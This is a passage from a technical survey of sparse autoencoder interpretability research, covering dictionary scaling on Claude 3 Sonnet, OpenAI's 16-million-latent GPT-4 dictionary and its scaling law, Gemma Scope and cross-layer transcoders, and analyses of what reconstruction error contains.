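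$$n^*\propto C^{a},\qquad s^*\propto C^{b},\qquad a+b=1$$

The exponents add up to one because the compute required is proportional to $n$ times $s$. The best dictionary size grew somewhat faster than the number of steps, so $a$ was a little more than one half, though the trend might change at larger budgets. Quadrupling the compute therefore slightly more than doubles the best number of latents and slightly less than doubles the amount of data, which leaves each latent with slightly less training data. The group used this analysis to choose the number of steps for the largest dictionary.

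The lowest achievable loss also fell roughly as a power law with compute. This shows that training worked as intended, but the loss combines only reconstruction error and the L1 penalty, so it doesn't directly measure interpretability. Templeton and colleagues found that, at least with their penalty weight, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that this was the best objective.

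### Testing what the latents stand for

Templeton and colleagues closely examined four latents, which they had described as "the Golden Gate Bridge", "brain sciences", "monuments and popular tourist attractions" and "transit infrastructure". They tested specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the latent is active. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about a thousand activations of each latent from 0 (text unrelated to the description) to 3 (text the description cleanly identified). The strongest activations all matched their descriptions well.

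Weak activations matched the latents' descriptions less well. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, was weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength might represent the model's confidence or how central an example is. Alternatively, the dictionary might have separated the features imperfectly, other features might be interfering, or the description might be slightly wrong. They point out that strong activations affect the model's output the most. Still, a description based on a latent's strongest activations may not fit many of the tokens on which the latent is active.

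The same latent was active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on photographs of the bridge. The photographs are especially good evidence that Sonnet itself connects the words with the picture, because the autoencoder was trained only on text and could not have learned that connection.

To test whether a latent affects the model's output, the group used steering, which means fixing a latent at a chosen value while the model runs. They split each activation into the reconstruction and the reconstruction error, changed one coefficient in the reconstruction, and left the error as it was. Setting latent $i$ to the value $c$ therefore changes the activation $x$ to

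$$x' = x + (c-z_i)\,d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's normal value and $d_i$ is its direction. They did this at every token. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

Steering shows that a direction can change the output in the way its description predicts. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because interesting effects usually required setting the latent to values it never reaches on its own. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because related latents are normally active together, while steering changes only one of them. The output usually became nonsense at around a hundred times the latent's highest observed value.

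They also compared steering with a latent to a simpler method that needs no dictionary. It takes the average activation on a few examples of a concept, subtracts the average on examples without it, and adds the difference to the model's activations. The simpler method worked about as well as the latent in two of seven cases and failed in the other five. But the group chose seven cases in which steering with a latent had already succeeded, and they usually gave the simpler method only one or two examples. This favoured the dictionary, and they acknowledge that the simpler method might do as well or better with more data.

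### The code-error latent

The most thorough case study concerns a latent that is active on mistakes in code, taken from the smallest dictionary. The group first noticed it on a Python function that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme but not in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. Nor was it limited to typos in code, since it was also active on division by zero, invalid inputs to functions, and programs that ended with an error.

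Steering worked in both directions. When the group set the latent to three times its maximum on correct code, Sonnet produced an error message for a nonexistent mistake. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output that the program would have produced without the bug. With a small change to the prompt, it rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on the prompt's wording. Templeton and colleagues suspect that the model has many features for different kinds of coding error, and do not think that this latent covers them all.

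Another latent was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including a function that only called another function to do the adding. Steering with this latent made Sonnet answer 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Both latents are hard to explain as responses to particular words.

The group also looked for intermediate steps in Sonnet's reasoning. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which it should complete with "Sacramento". They then switched off the active latents one at a time and measured how much each affected that answer. The five with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These were not the five most active latents, as the Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activation across the prompt and the California latent 97th. Templeton and colleagues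 call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

### Latents and neurons

An SAE would be of little use if its latents just copied individual neurons. To check whether they did, Templeton and colleagues measured how strongly each latent in a random sample from the smallest dictionary correlated with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, the level at which a neuron accounts for only 9% of the variance in a latent's activation. The group also compared a random selection of latents with their best-matching neurons and found almost no similarity in meaning.

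"Scaling Monosemanticity" then compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each one and used it to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents, which also scored higher for specificity. Because these samples were random, they represent the dictionary as a whole better than the hand-picked examples do. The typical latent was easier to describe than the typical neuron, though some researchers have since made a stronger case for neurons. The comparison did not test whether a small group of neurons could replace one latent.

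### San Francisco in three dictionaries

Comparing the three dictionaries for the same layer showed what the added latents represented. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven. The new latents had directions close to that of the original, but each represented something more specific. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this pattern, called feature splitting, in their one-layer model.

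Their clearest example was base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for such strings, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One was mostly active on letters and another on digits. The team at first saw no rule for the third, then noticed that it was active on strings that encode ordinary readable text.

The larger dictionary's split between letters and digits also matched a distinction the model uses when predicting the next token. Two digits in a row normally form a single token, so after a token with one digit, the next token is unlikely to start with a digit. The digit latent therefore raised the probability of digits much less than the letter latent did.

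Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, that an unlimited dictionary would find. A small dictionary would then summarise each cluster with one latent, and choosing the right dictionary size would matter less than it seems. But according to Dorrell's analysis, an unlimited dictionary trained with an L1 penalty can become a lookup table. Latents would keep splitting past any ideal set, and each new one might still look sensible on inspection.

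As the number of live latents grew from about one million to 2.7 million to 12 million, the number of San Francisco latents grew from one to two to eleven, so the city kept roughly one live latent in a million. If every topic grew at this rate, splitting would account for all of the growth and the larger dictionaries would contain no new topics. One example can't settle this, and Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries whose nearest latents in the smallest dictionary all seemed unrelated to earthquakes.

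The larger dictionaries therefore both split old latents and added new ones. The group did not measure how much of each occurred, or count how many latents from the smallest dictionary had a recognisable counterpart in the largest.

### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues measured how many concepts the dictionaries cover. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether the concept, or part of it, was the most important thing in the description. The description "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count, but it would just barely count if "especially" replaced "such as".

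Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest had clear gaps. Although Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, the group found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To find out what decides whether a concept gets a latent, they took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose names that consist of one word with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. Common elements almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have one was about the same in all four categories. It was lower for larger dictionaries, and in each case it was slightly below

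$$f \approx \frac{1}{n_{\text{live}}}$$

where $n_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live latents. When the group multiplied each concept's frequency by this number, the curves for the three dictionaries almost coincided.

For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, the formula gives one appearance per 12 million tokens, or about 83 per billion. For the smallest, it gives nearly a thousand per billion. A concept that appears once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the largest one had. If 65% of its latents were still dead, it would need almost three billion in total.

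The compute needed would grow even faster than the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues assume that an autoencoder must train on a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, so the amount of data it needs grows in proportion to the number of latents. Since compute scales with the number of latents times the amount of data, 83 times as many latents would take about 7,000 times as much compute. The group thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet did. Anthropic's announcement likewise described the features found as a small subset of the concepts the model had learned.

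Some of the latents counted as dead may have stood for very rare concepts. Suppose a latent is active only on a concept that appears on average once in 12 million tokens, and that the appearances are independent. The chance that it is never active in a ten-million-token test is $e^{-10/12}$, or about 43%. Real latents are usually also weakly active on related text, which would lower their chance of being counted as dead.

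Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern may come from Zipf's law, a rule of thumb that the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as common as the most common one. If a dictionary covers the most common concepts first, doubling its size would halve the frequency of the rarest concept it covers. The study covered only concepts with a distinctive name, since there is no simple way to count how often something like an error in code appears.

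### Whose frequencies matter

The autoencoders' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. The rare elements might have lacked a latent because Sonnet had barely learned them, or because they seldom appeared in the autoencoder's training text. An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) helps to separate these explanations. The 34-million-latent dictionary had few latents specific to biological weapons. When researchers added artificial text on the subject to the autoencoder's training data, it learned more specific ones, including one for modifying pathogens. Sonnet had not changed, so the new latents resulted from the added text. Anthropic presented this as an informal result and did not report how many new latents the autoencoder learned.

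*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar gap in SAEs for bird photographs. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and the autoencoder had no latent for them. The paper also warns about measuring coverage by how well latents match labelled concepts. Across dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents, the scores rose steadily with size even when the dictionaries were untrained, because a larger dictionary offers more chances for a match. Templeton and colleagues limited this problem by looking at only five latents per concept and having a person check the descriptions, but they did not run the test on an untrained dictionary.

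### What a missing latent means

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two latents could identify together if one stood for large cities that are not capitals and the other for places in New York state. A London borough might likewise be represented by a combination of more general latents. The information could also be in the reconstruction error, or the borough might have a latent that was not among the five most active. The 60% figure is therefore the share of boroughs for which the group found a dedicated latent, and Sonnet may represent the others just as well.

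A latent for New York City would not prove that Sonnet has a single feature for it. Even if Sonnet represents the city only as a combination of the two general features, a large enough dictionary would still gain from a dedicated latent, just as it gains from merging planted features that often appear together. The gain is larger for more common combinations, so this could also produce a frequency threshold. The completeness study shows that larger dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts, but it cannot show whether Sonnet has a separate feature for each.

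### Does a latent activate whenever it should?

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they chose which latents to study closely for their ease of interpretation, and did not present them as typical. They knew of no principled way to balance better reconstruction against greater sparsity, and they believed that shrinkage from the L1 penalty did significant harm. Outside researchers could not repeat the work because Sonnet is a private model and Anthropic did not publish its size.

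Sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent is active when its concept is present, was also difficult to measure. A latent for harmful requests could be active only on harmful requests and still miss most of them. Testing for this requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, which is hard to produce. The latent's description might also be too broad. If a latent described as "dogs" represents only dogs in veterinary records, it is not failing when it is inactive on text about other dogs.

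Bricken and colleagues had measured sensitivity for a few latents with simple definitions, such as the one for Arabic script. That latent was inactive on several examples of the Arabic prefix for "the", but another latent specific to Arabic script was active on exactly those examples. The dictionary had kept the information, but anyone who used only the main latent to find Arabic text would have missed some of the text.

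A year after the Sonnet experiment, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduced a way to test thousands of latents without describing them. For each latent, a language model was shown 15 texts that activated it and wrote ten similar ones, and the researchers counted how many of the new texts also activated the latent. They tested latents from a dictionary of about a million for the small open model Gemma 2 2B, and most did well. But of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

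People compared the generated texts with real examples that activated the same latent. They rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Flaws in the generated texts therefore do not explain most of the failures.

Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, in seven kinds of SAE and at sizes of up to a million latents. They left out latents that were too rare or were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples, which excluded 79% of those in the million-latent dictionaries. Splitting alone does not explain the decline, because a latent for a narrower concept could still get a perfect score by being active on text like its own examples. The lower scores suggest that larger dictionaries have more latents that are inactive on some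 inputs for reasons a person cannot see in the latents' examples.

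## GPT-4: a 16-million-latent dictionary and its scaling law

Anthropic's work on Sonnet left two practical problems. Almost two thirds of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, and the training loss combined error with sparsity, so it did not show how the error alone changed as the dictionary grew. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, worked on both problems while building a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. They used TopK, which fixes the number of active latents at $k$, so they could compare the errors of different dictionaries at the same sparsity.

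The researchers took activations from the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They chose a layer near the end because it should contain many features, but avoided the very last layers because those specialise in predicting the next token. They used 64-token pieces of text, which they admit may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They trained the largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens, and ran many of the experiments that needed less compute on GPT-2 small, a public model from 2019 whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

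### Keeping latents alive

A TopK autoencoder reconstructs its input from only the $k$ highest-scoring latents. A latent that never ranks among them doesn't affect the reconstruction, so training doesn't change it and it can stay dead indefinitely. When Gao and colleagues took no steps to prevent this in a test on GPT-2 small, using two million latents and $k=32$, up to 90% of the latents died.

One of their two remedies changes how the latents are initialized. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines its score, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues chose the decoder directions at random and set each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. At the start of training, each latent therefore scores highest on the activations it can already help reconstruct. Training can then move the two directions apart. This initialization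 also substantially lowered the reconstruction error.

The other remedy is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It works as follows:

1. During training, flag every latent that has not been active for ten million tokens.
2. For each activation, compute what the ordinary reconstruction missed, $e=x-\hat{x}$.
3. Take the flagged latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and use them to build an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that error.
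4. Add the squared error of the estimate to the training loss, with a small weight:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

The extra loss trains the dead latents to reconstruct the parts of the activations that the live latents miss, until some of the dead latents score highly enough to be selected in the normal way. It adds only about 10% to the compute used in training.

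With both remedies, 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead. That leaves about 15.6 million live ones, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which had twice as many latents in total. The test is lenient, since a latent counts as live if it activates just once in ten million tokens. AuxK also trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, whether or not that error contains any features.

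A TopK autoencoder can overfit to the value of $k$ used in training. When Gao and colleagues let a trained autoencoder use more than $k$ latents, its reconstruction error improved slightly at first and then became much worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with $4k$ active latents and weighted by one eighth, fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at the original $k$.

### How much training a larger dictionary needs

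For GPT-4, the number of training tokens a dictionary needed before its error stopped improving grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. A dictionary 128 times as large therefore needs about 23 times as many tokens. The compute per token is roughly proportional to $n$, so training the larger dictionary takes about 3,000 times as much compute.

The exponent is below one, so each latent in a larger dictionary gets less training data. At $k=32$, the average latent is active once every 4,096 tokens in a dictionary of 131,072, but only once every 524,288 tokens in a dictionary of 16.8 million. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must eventually break, or the data for each latent would shrink towards nothing. Templeton and colleagues had assumed that the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. If they are right about very large dictionaries, the compute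 needed for training will rise even faster than the GPT-4 trend suggests.

OpenAI did not have enough compute to keep training the 16-million-latent dictionary until its error stopped falling, so the scaling law, which describes fully trained dictionaries, does not cover it.

### The scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained many smaller dictionaries on GPT-4 with different values of $n$ and $k$, and fitted one formula to their errors:

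$$L(n,k)=\exp(\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_n\ln n+\gamma\ln k\,\ln n)+\exp(\zeta+\eta\ln k)$$

Here $L$ is the unexplained share of variance after full training. In the first term, the fit puts $\beta_n$ at $-0.017$, $\beta_k$ at $0.26$, $\gamma$ at $-0.042$ and $\alpha$ at $-0.50$. In the second, $\eta$ is $-0.085$ and $\zeta$ is $-1.32$. The formula is easier to read when written as powers of $n$ and $k$:

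$$L(n,k)\approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)}+0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term is the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows. The constant $\alpha$ sets its overall size. How fast it shrinks depends partly on $\beta_n$ but mostly on $\gamma$, which multiplies $\ln k$, so extra latents reduce the error faster when more latents may be active at once. Allowing more active latents also reduces this term in any dictionary with more than about 490 latents, because $\gamma$ then outweighs the positive $\beta_k$.

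The second term is the error floor. It does not contain $n$, so according to the fit, no increase in dictionary size reduces it. The constant $\zeta$ sets its height, and with the fitted $\eta$, the floor falls by about 6% each time $k$ doubles.

At $k=32$, the formula becomes

$$L(n,32)\approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163}+0.199$$

For 131,072 latents, the two terms are 0.220 and 0.199, so about 42% of the variance is unexplained. The table gives the same calculation for larger dictionaries and for $k=256$. All of these errors are calculated from the published constants, not measured.

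| Latents | Unexplained at $k=32$ | Unexplained at $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Gao and colleagues plot this fit for dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, so the row for 16.8 million is an extrapolation, and the row for a billion is a much larger one.

At $k=32$, multiplying the dictionary size by 128 lowers the error by 12 percentage points, and multiplying it by another 60 lowers it by only five more. The error is the sum of a fixed floor and a term that shrinks as the dictionary grows. Halving the shrinking term takes about 71 times as many latents. At 16.8 million latents, the floor makes up two thirds of the error, and getting within one percentage point of it would take roughly 24 trillion latents.

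Allowing more active latents reduces the error much more easily than enlarging the dictionary. According to the fit, a dictionary of 131,072 latents with $k=256$ does as well as one of 16.8 million with $k=32$. But a person then has to read eight times as many latents to understand one token. Also, 32 active latents may have been too few. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on two much smaller models suggested that latents start to mix features when fewer than about 200 can be active, and a larger dictionary does not fix that.

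The formula only holds when $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions. An autoencoder with as many active latents as dimensions can reconstruct any activation exactly from a fixed set of directions, so it doesn't need to learn sparse features. In GPT-2 small, the trends began to bend at around $k=256$ and broke down at $k=512$, where the autoencoder had learned many latents that, like principal components, were active on a large share of tokens.

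### Why there is a floor

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, because a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct every activation perfectly by acting as a lookup table. They added the second term because it made the formula fit the data much better. The floor therefore describes a part of the error that barely changes across the sizes they could train, rather than a limit that holds at every size.

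The researchers say they do not fully understand why the scaling law needs a constant term, but they guess that GPT-4's activations mix components with different amounts of structure. As an autoencoder grows, it learns the most structured components quickly and the less structured ones slowly, and some of what is left may be pure noise. To test how noise behaves, they trained autoencoders on random vectors with 768 dimensions. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for real activations from GPT-2 small. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and more than 30 million times as many for the random vectors. Over any practical range, the error from noise-like components would therefore look like a constant.

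This experiment shows that noise could produce a floor, but it doesn't establish that noise causes the one in GPT-4. Any component that sparse directions represent inefficiently would have a similar effect. Later work on Gemma 2 examined what the leftover error contains.

The height of the floor is also uncertain. In a separate fit, Gao and colleagues measured the lowest error they could reach for a given amount of compute, without waiting for training to finish:

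$$L(C)=0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used, as a fraction of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. This formula has a floor of 9%. The joint law's floor is still about 16% at $k=512$, the highest value they tried, so the two fits disagree widely. Both extrapolate well beyond the data, and small changes in how the curve bends can move the floor a long way. There is better evidence that part of the error shrinks slowly than there is for any particular estimate of its size. Even the formula with the lower floor gives an error of about 15% for an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4. The joint law also describes only one layer, and the error differs from layer to layer.

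### Two fidelity scores for one dictionary

Gao and colleagues also measured the downstream loss when reconstructions from the 16-million-latent dictionary replaced GPT-4's activations. They describe the result in two ways, one of which makes the reconstructions seem much better than the other does.

By the older measure, the dictionary scores 98.2%. This is the share of loss recovered,

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{zero}}-\ell_{\text{SAE}}}{\ell_{\text{zero}}-\ell}$$

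where $\ell$ is GPT-4's normal loss, $\ell_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $\ell_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. By the measure they prefer, GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicts only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Both numbers can be right because they compare the increase in loss with different things. Setting the residual stream to zero deletes everything the model has computed up to that layer, so $\ell_{\text{zero}}$ is very high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal loss is 2 and that zeroing raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18, since 1.8% of the gap of 10 is 0.18. That increase is small compared with 10, but a language model's loss falls so slowly as training compute grows that an increase of 0.18 could easily undo the gains from a tenfold increase in compute.

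The 10% figure is more informative, because the comparison is with a model that someone might use. It describes average loss, not the share of GPT-4's features that the dictionary contains or the share of its knowledge that survives. The damaged GPT-4 may have quite different strengths from a smaller model with the same average loss. Still, a researcher who explained every latent perfectly would have explained a considerably weaker model than GPT-4.

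### Are the latents in larger dictionaries better?

A low error does not guarantee useful latents, so Gao and colleagues developed three further tests and ran them mainly on GPT-2 small, for many combinations of $n$ and $k$.

The first uses 61 yes-or-no tasks based on features one might expect a good dictionary to contain. They include recognising the language of a text, the sentiment of a review, the topic of a news story, a person's occupation, and whether a text is base64. For each task, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each latent's score and kept the best latent's result. More latents generally improved the results. Raising $k$ also improved them up to a point, but raising it further made them worse.

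The result for $n$ is less impressive than it looks, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by chance, as the bird-photograph study showed with untrained dictionaries. The GPT-4 results avoid this problem because the scores improved while a single dictionary of fixed size was being trained without the labels. In the 16-million-latent dictionary, latents that matched the tasks only started to develop after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training.

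The second test checks whether a simple rule can predict when a latent is active. An earlier automatic scoring method gave high scores to rules that were too broad, such as "stop" for a latent that was active only at the end of phrases like "don't stop". Gao and colleagues wanted to penalise false alarms as well as misses. For each latent, a program called Neuron to Graph takes up to 16 examples and finds the shortest stretch of text in each that still activates the latent to at least half its original strength. It then replaces individual tokens to find which ones matter. The result is a set of short token patterns, some with wildcards.

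These patterns predicted latents best in dictionaries with many latents and a small $k$. But they can only describe simple latents, so a dictionary scores better on this test if its latents are tied to particular words or phrases, and splitting a general latent into several narrow ones might raise its score. Gao and colleagues also replaced every latent's real activation with the value its patterns predicted, rebuilt GPT-2's activations from those values, and ran the model on the result. In the best case, the model did better than one that predicts each token from the previous token alone, but most of what the original reconstruction had preserved was lost, so the patterns explain only a small part of what the latents do.

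The third test looks at effects on the output. If the model computes with features, removing one should change a few predictions a lot and leave the rest alone. The researchers removed one latent at a time and recorded the change in the score of every possible token, at that position and the ones just after it. They then calculated

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

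where $\Delta$ is the list of all $N$ changes. If $m$ of the scores change by the same amount and the others don't change at all, this equals $m/N$, so it measures the share of scores that are effectively affected. For latents it was 10–14%. For single dimensions of the residual stream it was 60%, close to the 64% expected from random vectors. Adding latents generally made the effects sparser. So did raising $k$, until $k=512$.

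| Test on GPT-2 small | More latents | More active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled tasks | Better | Better, then worse |
| Token patterns | Better | Worse |
| Sparse effects on output | Better | Better, then worse at 512 |

Larger dictionaries therefore do better on all three tests, though on two of them the improvement has a reason other than finding more features. No single $k$ is best, because latents are easiest to describe at a lower $k$ than the one that makes them most useful for the tasks or gives them the most specific effects.

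When Gao and colleagues inspected the latents by eye, most of those for GPT-2 small seemed interpretable, even on randomly chosen examples and not just the ones that activated them most strongly. For GPT-4, they found more complex latents, including some that respond to one concept in several languages and some for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But they acknowledged that many latents, especially those for GPT-4, were active on a mixture of unrelated things. They thought better methods, more latents and more training data might solve this.

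### Larger models need larger dictionaries

The same group trained dictionaries on a series of smaller models with the same design as GPT-4, the smallest of which used about a millionth of GPT-4's training compute. With $k$ fixed at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and each doubling of the dictionary reduced the error by less. A dictionary size that works well for one model may therefore be too small for a larger one.

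Gao and colleagues do not establish why. A larger model may have more features, which would call for more latents. It may also represent more of them at once, in which case keeping $k$ at 32 would become more limiting as models grow. The difference matters because raising $k$ takes much less compute than multiplying the size of the dictionary.

### Large dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI published its code, its dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing the 16-million-latent dictionary. Later large dictionaries mostly spread their latents over many layers of a model.

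Google's Gemma Scope 2 is the largest of these by coverage. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in December 2025, and anyone can download it. It includes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The widest SAEs have about a million latents, a sixteenth as many as OpenAI's, and are available for four layers of each model. Between 10 and 150 latents are active per token, depending on the version. In the one-billion-parameter model, wider dictionaries and more active latents per token improved reconstruction but did not significantly affect how well a language model could explain the latents. McDougall and colleagues say it is still an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice.

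*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a different kind of dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder, which Anthropic has trained with more latents in total than OpenAI's dictionary. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons that reads the residual stream and adds its output back to it. An SAE reconstructs the activation it reads, whereas a transcoder reads the block's input and predicts the block's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the block outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest, trained on the small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million latents. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the total across all layers, so each layer has far fewer latents than OpenAI's dictionary has for its single layer.

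The Haiku transcoder left 21.7% of the variance unexplained, with an average of 235 latents active per token. A 10-million-latent transcoder for a much smaller, 18-layer model left about 11.5% unexplained, with 88 active. The larger model's transcoder had almost twice the error even though it had three times as many latents and more of them were active, which fits OpenAI's finding about model size. These figures can't be compared directly with the GPT-4 scaling law, because predicting a block's output is a different task from rebuilding the residual stream.

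Errors that look modest in one layer add up when a dictionary stands in for a whole model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neuron blocks in the 18-layer model with the 10-million-latent transcoder. On prompts that the original model had answered correctly but without great confidence, the result chose the same next token about half the time. To study real prompts, they therefore add the error back as separate terms. These terms restore the model's exact output, but nobody can interpret them. When they gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost everything their method found on the scrambled words was error. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

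Ameisen and colleagues think some of the remaining error arises because their dictionaries are too small to have a latent for every concept the model knows. As they added latents, the error fell and automatic interpretability scores rose, but they also trained larger dictionaries for longer, so size was not the only difference. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on another test, in which the team changed some activations and compared the effects on the real model with those on its reconstructed version. The effects diverged as the changes passed through more layers, somewhat more so with larger dictionaries.

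The latents also became more specific as the dictionaries grew. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but each relevant latent was active on only some. The researchers often had to group related latents by hand before they could describe what the model was doing. A smaller dictionary might have given them more general latents but would also have captured less of the model's computation.

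## Gemma 2: what the reconstruction error contains

Gao and colleagues could only guess at what makes up GPT-4's error floor, the part of the error that extra latents did not seem to remove. Most later work on this question uses Gemma 2, because Google published both the model and Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for it that each have about 16,000 to a million latents.

Anders and Bloom (2024) had already suggested several competing explanations in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers might be training SAEs badly or allowing too few active latents, part of the signal might be too dense for a sparse code, or the assumptions behind the method might be wrong.

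Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, express similar possibilities in a formula. They suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of features, with directions $y_i$ and strengths $w_i$, plus a remainder that does not fit this description. If the dictionary has learned the $m$ most common features, the error is

$$x-\hat{x}=\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i+\mathrm{Dense}(x)+\mathrm{Introduced}(x)$$

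The sum contains the features that the dictionary has not learned. $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ is the part of $x$ that no sparse sum of fixed directions can express, such as noise or perhaps some kinds of curved feature. $\mathrm{Introduced}(x)$ is the autoencoder's error on features it has learned, which arises when the encoder activates the wrong latents or gives them the wrong coefficients, or when the latents' directions are slightly off. A larger dictionary should reduce the sum but may not reduce the other two terms.

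### Features too rare to learn

In July 2024, Anthropic published "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", an informal note by its interpretability researcher Chris Olah. It raises the possibility that the vast majority of a model's features are too rare for dictionary learning to find. The largest Sonnet dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude has also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found. There might also be many features for memorised pieces of text. Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows fainter stars as it improves. Unless the method becomes orders of magnitude more efficient, it may never find features below some frequency.

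Olah added that these features matter less because they are uncommon, but together they could make up a good deal of the error. Suppose that the $i$th most common feature is present on one token in $i$, which roughly fits the frequency threshold for concepts in Sonnet. The average token then contains about 17 of the 12 million most common features. It also contains about $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ of the features ranked between 12 million and 1.2 billion, though each of those is very rare. Nobody knows whether features follow this pattern.

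### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues looked for these missing features indirectly, by asking how much of the error they could predict from the activation. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through each model and discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of them, they fitted the matrix $B$ that minimises

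$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (x-\hat{x})-Bx\rVert_2^2$$

and they tested it on the other 97,000. Depending on the dictionary, this linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. Another linear fit, which predicted only the squared length of the error, captured between 70% and 95% of its variance.

A small example shows why missing features make the error linearly predictable. Suppose an activation is $x=w_1y_1+w_2y_2$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and the dictionary has a latent only for $y_1$. The error is $w_2y_2$, which is a linear function of the activation because it is the projection of $x$ onto $y_2$. Now suppose the dictionary has both latents, but the encoder outputs zero for the first feature whenever $w_1$ is below a threshold. The error is then $w_1y_1$ below the threshold and zero above it, and no linear map fits both cases.

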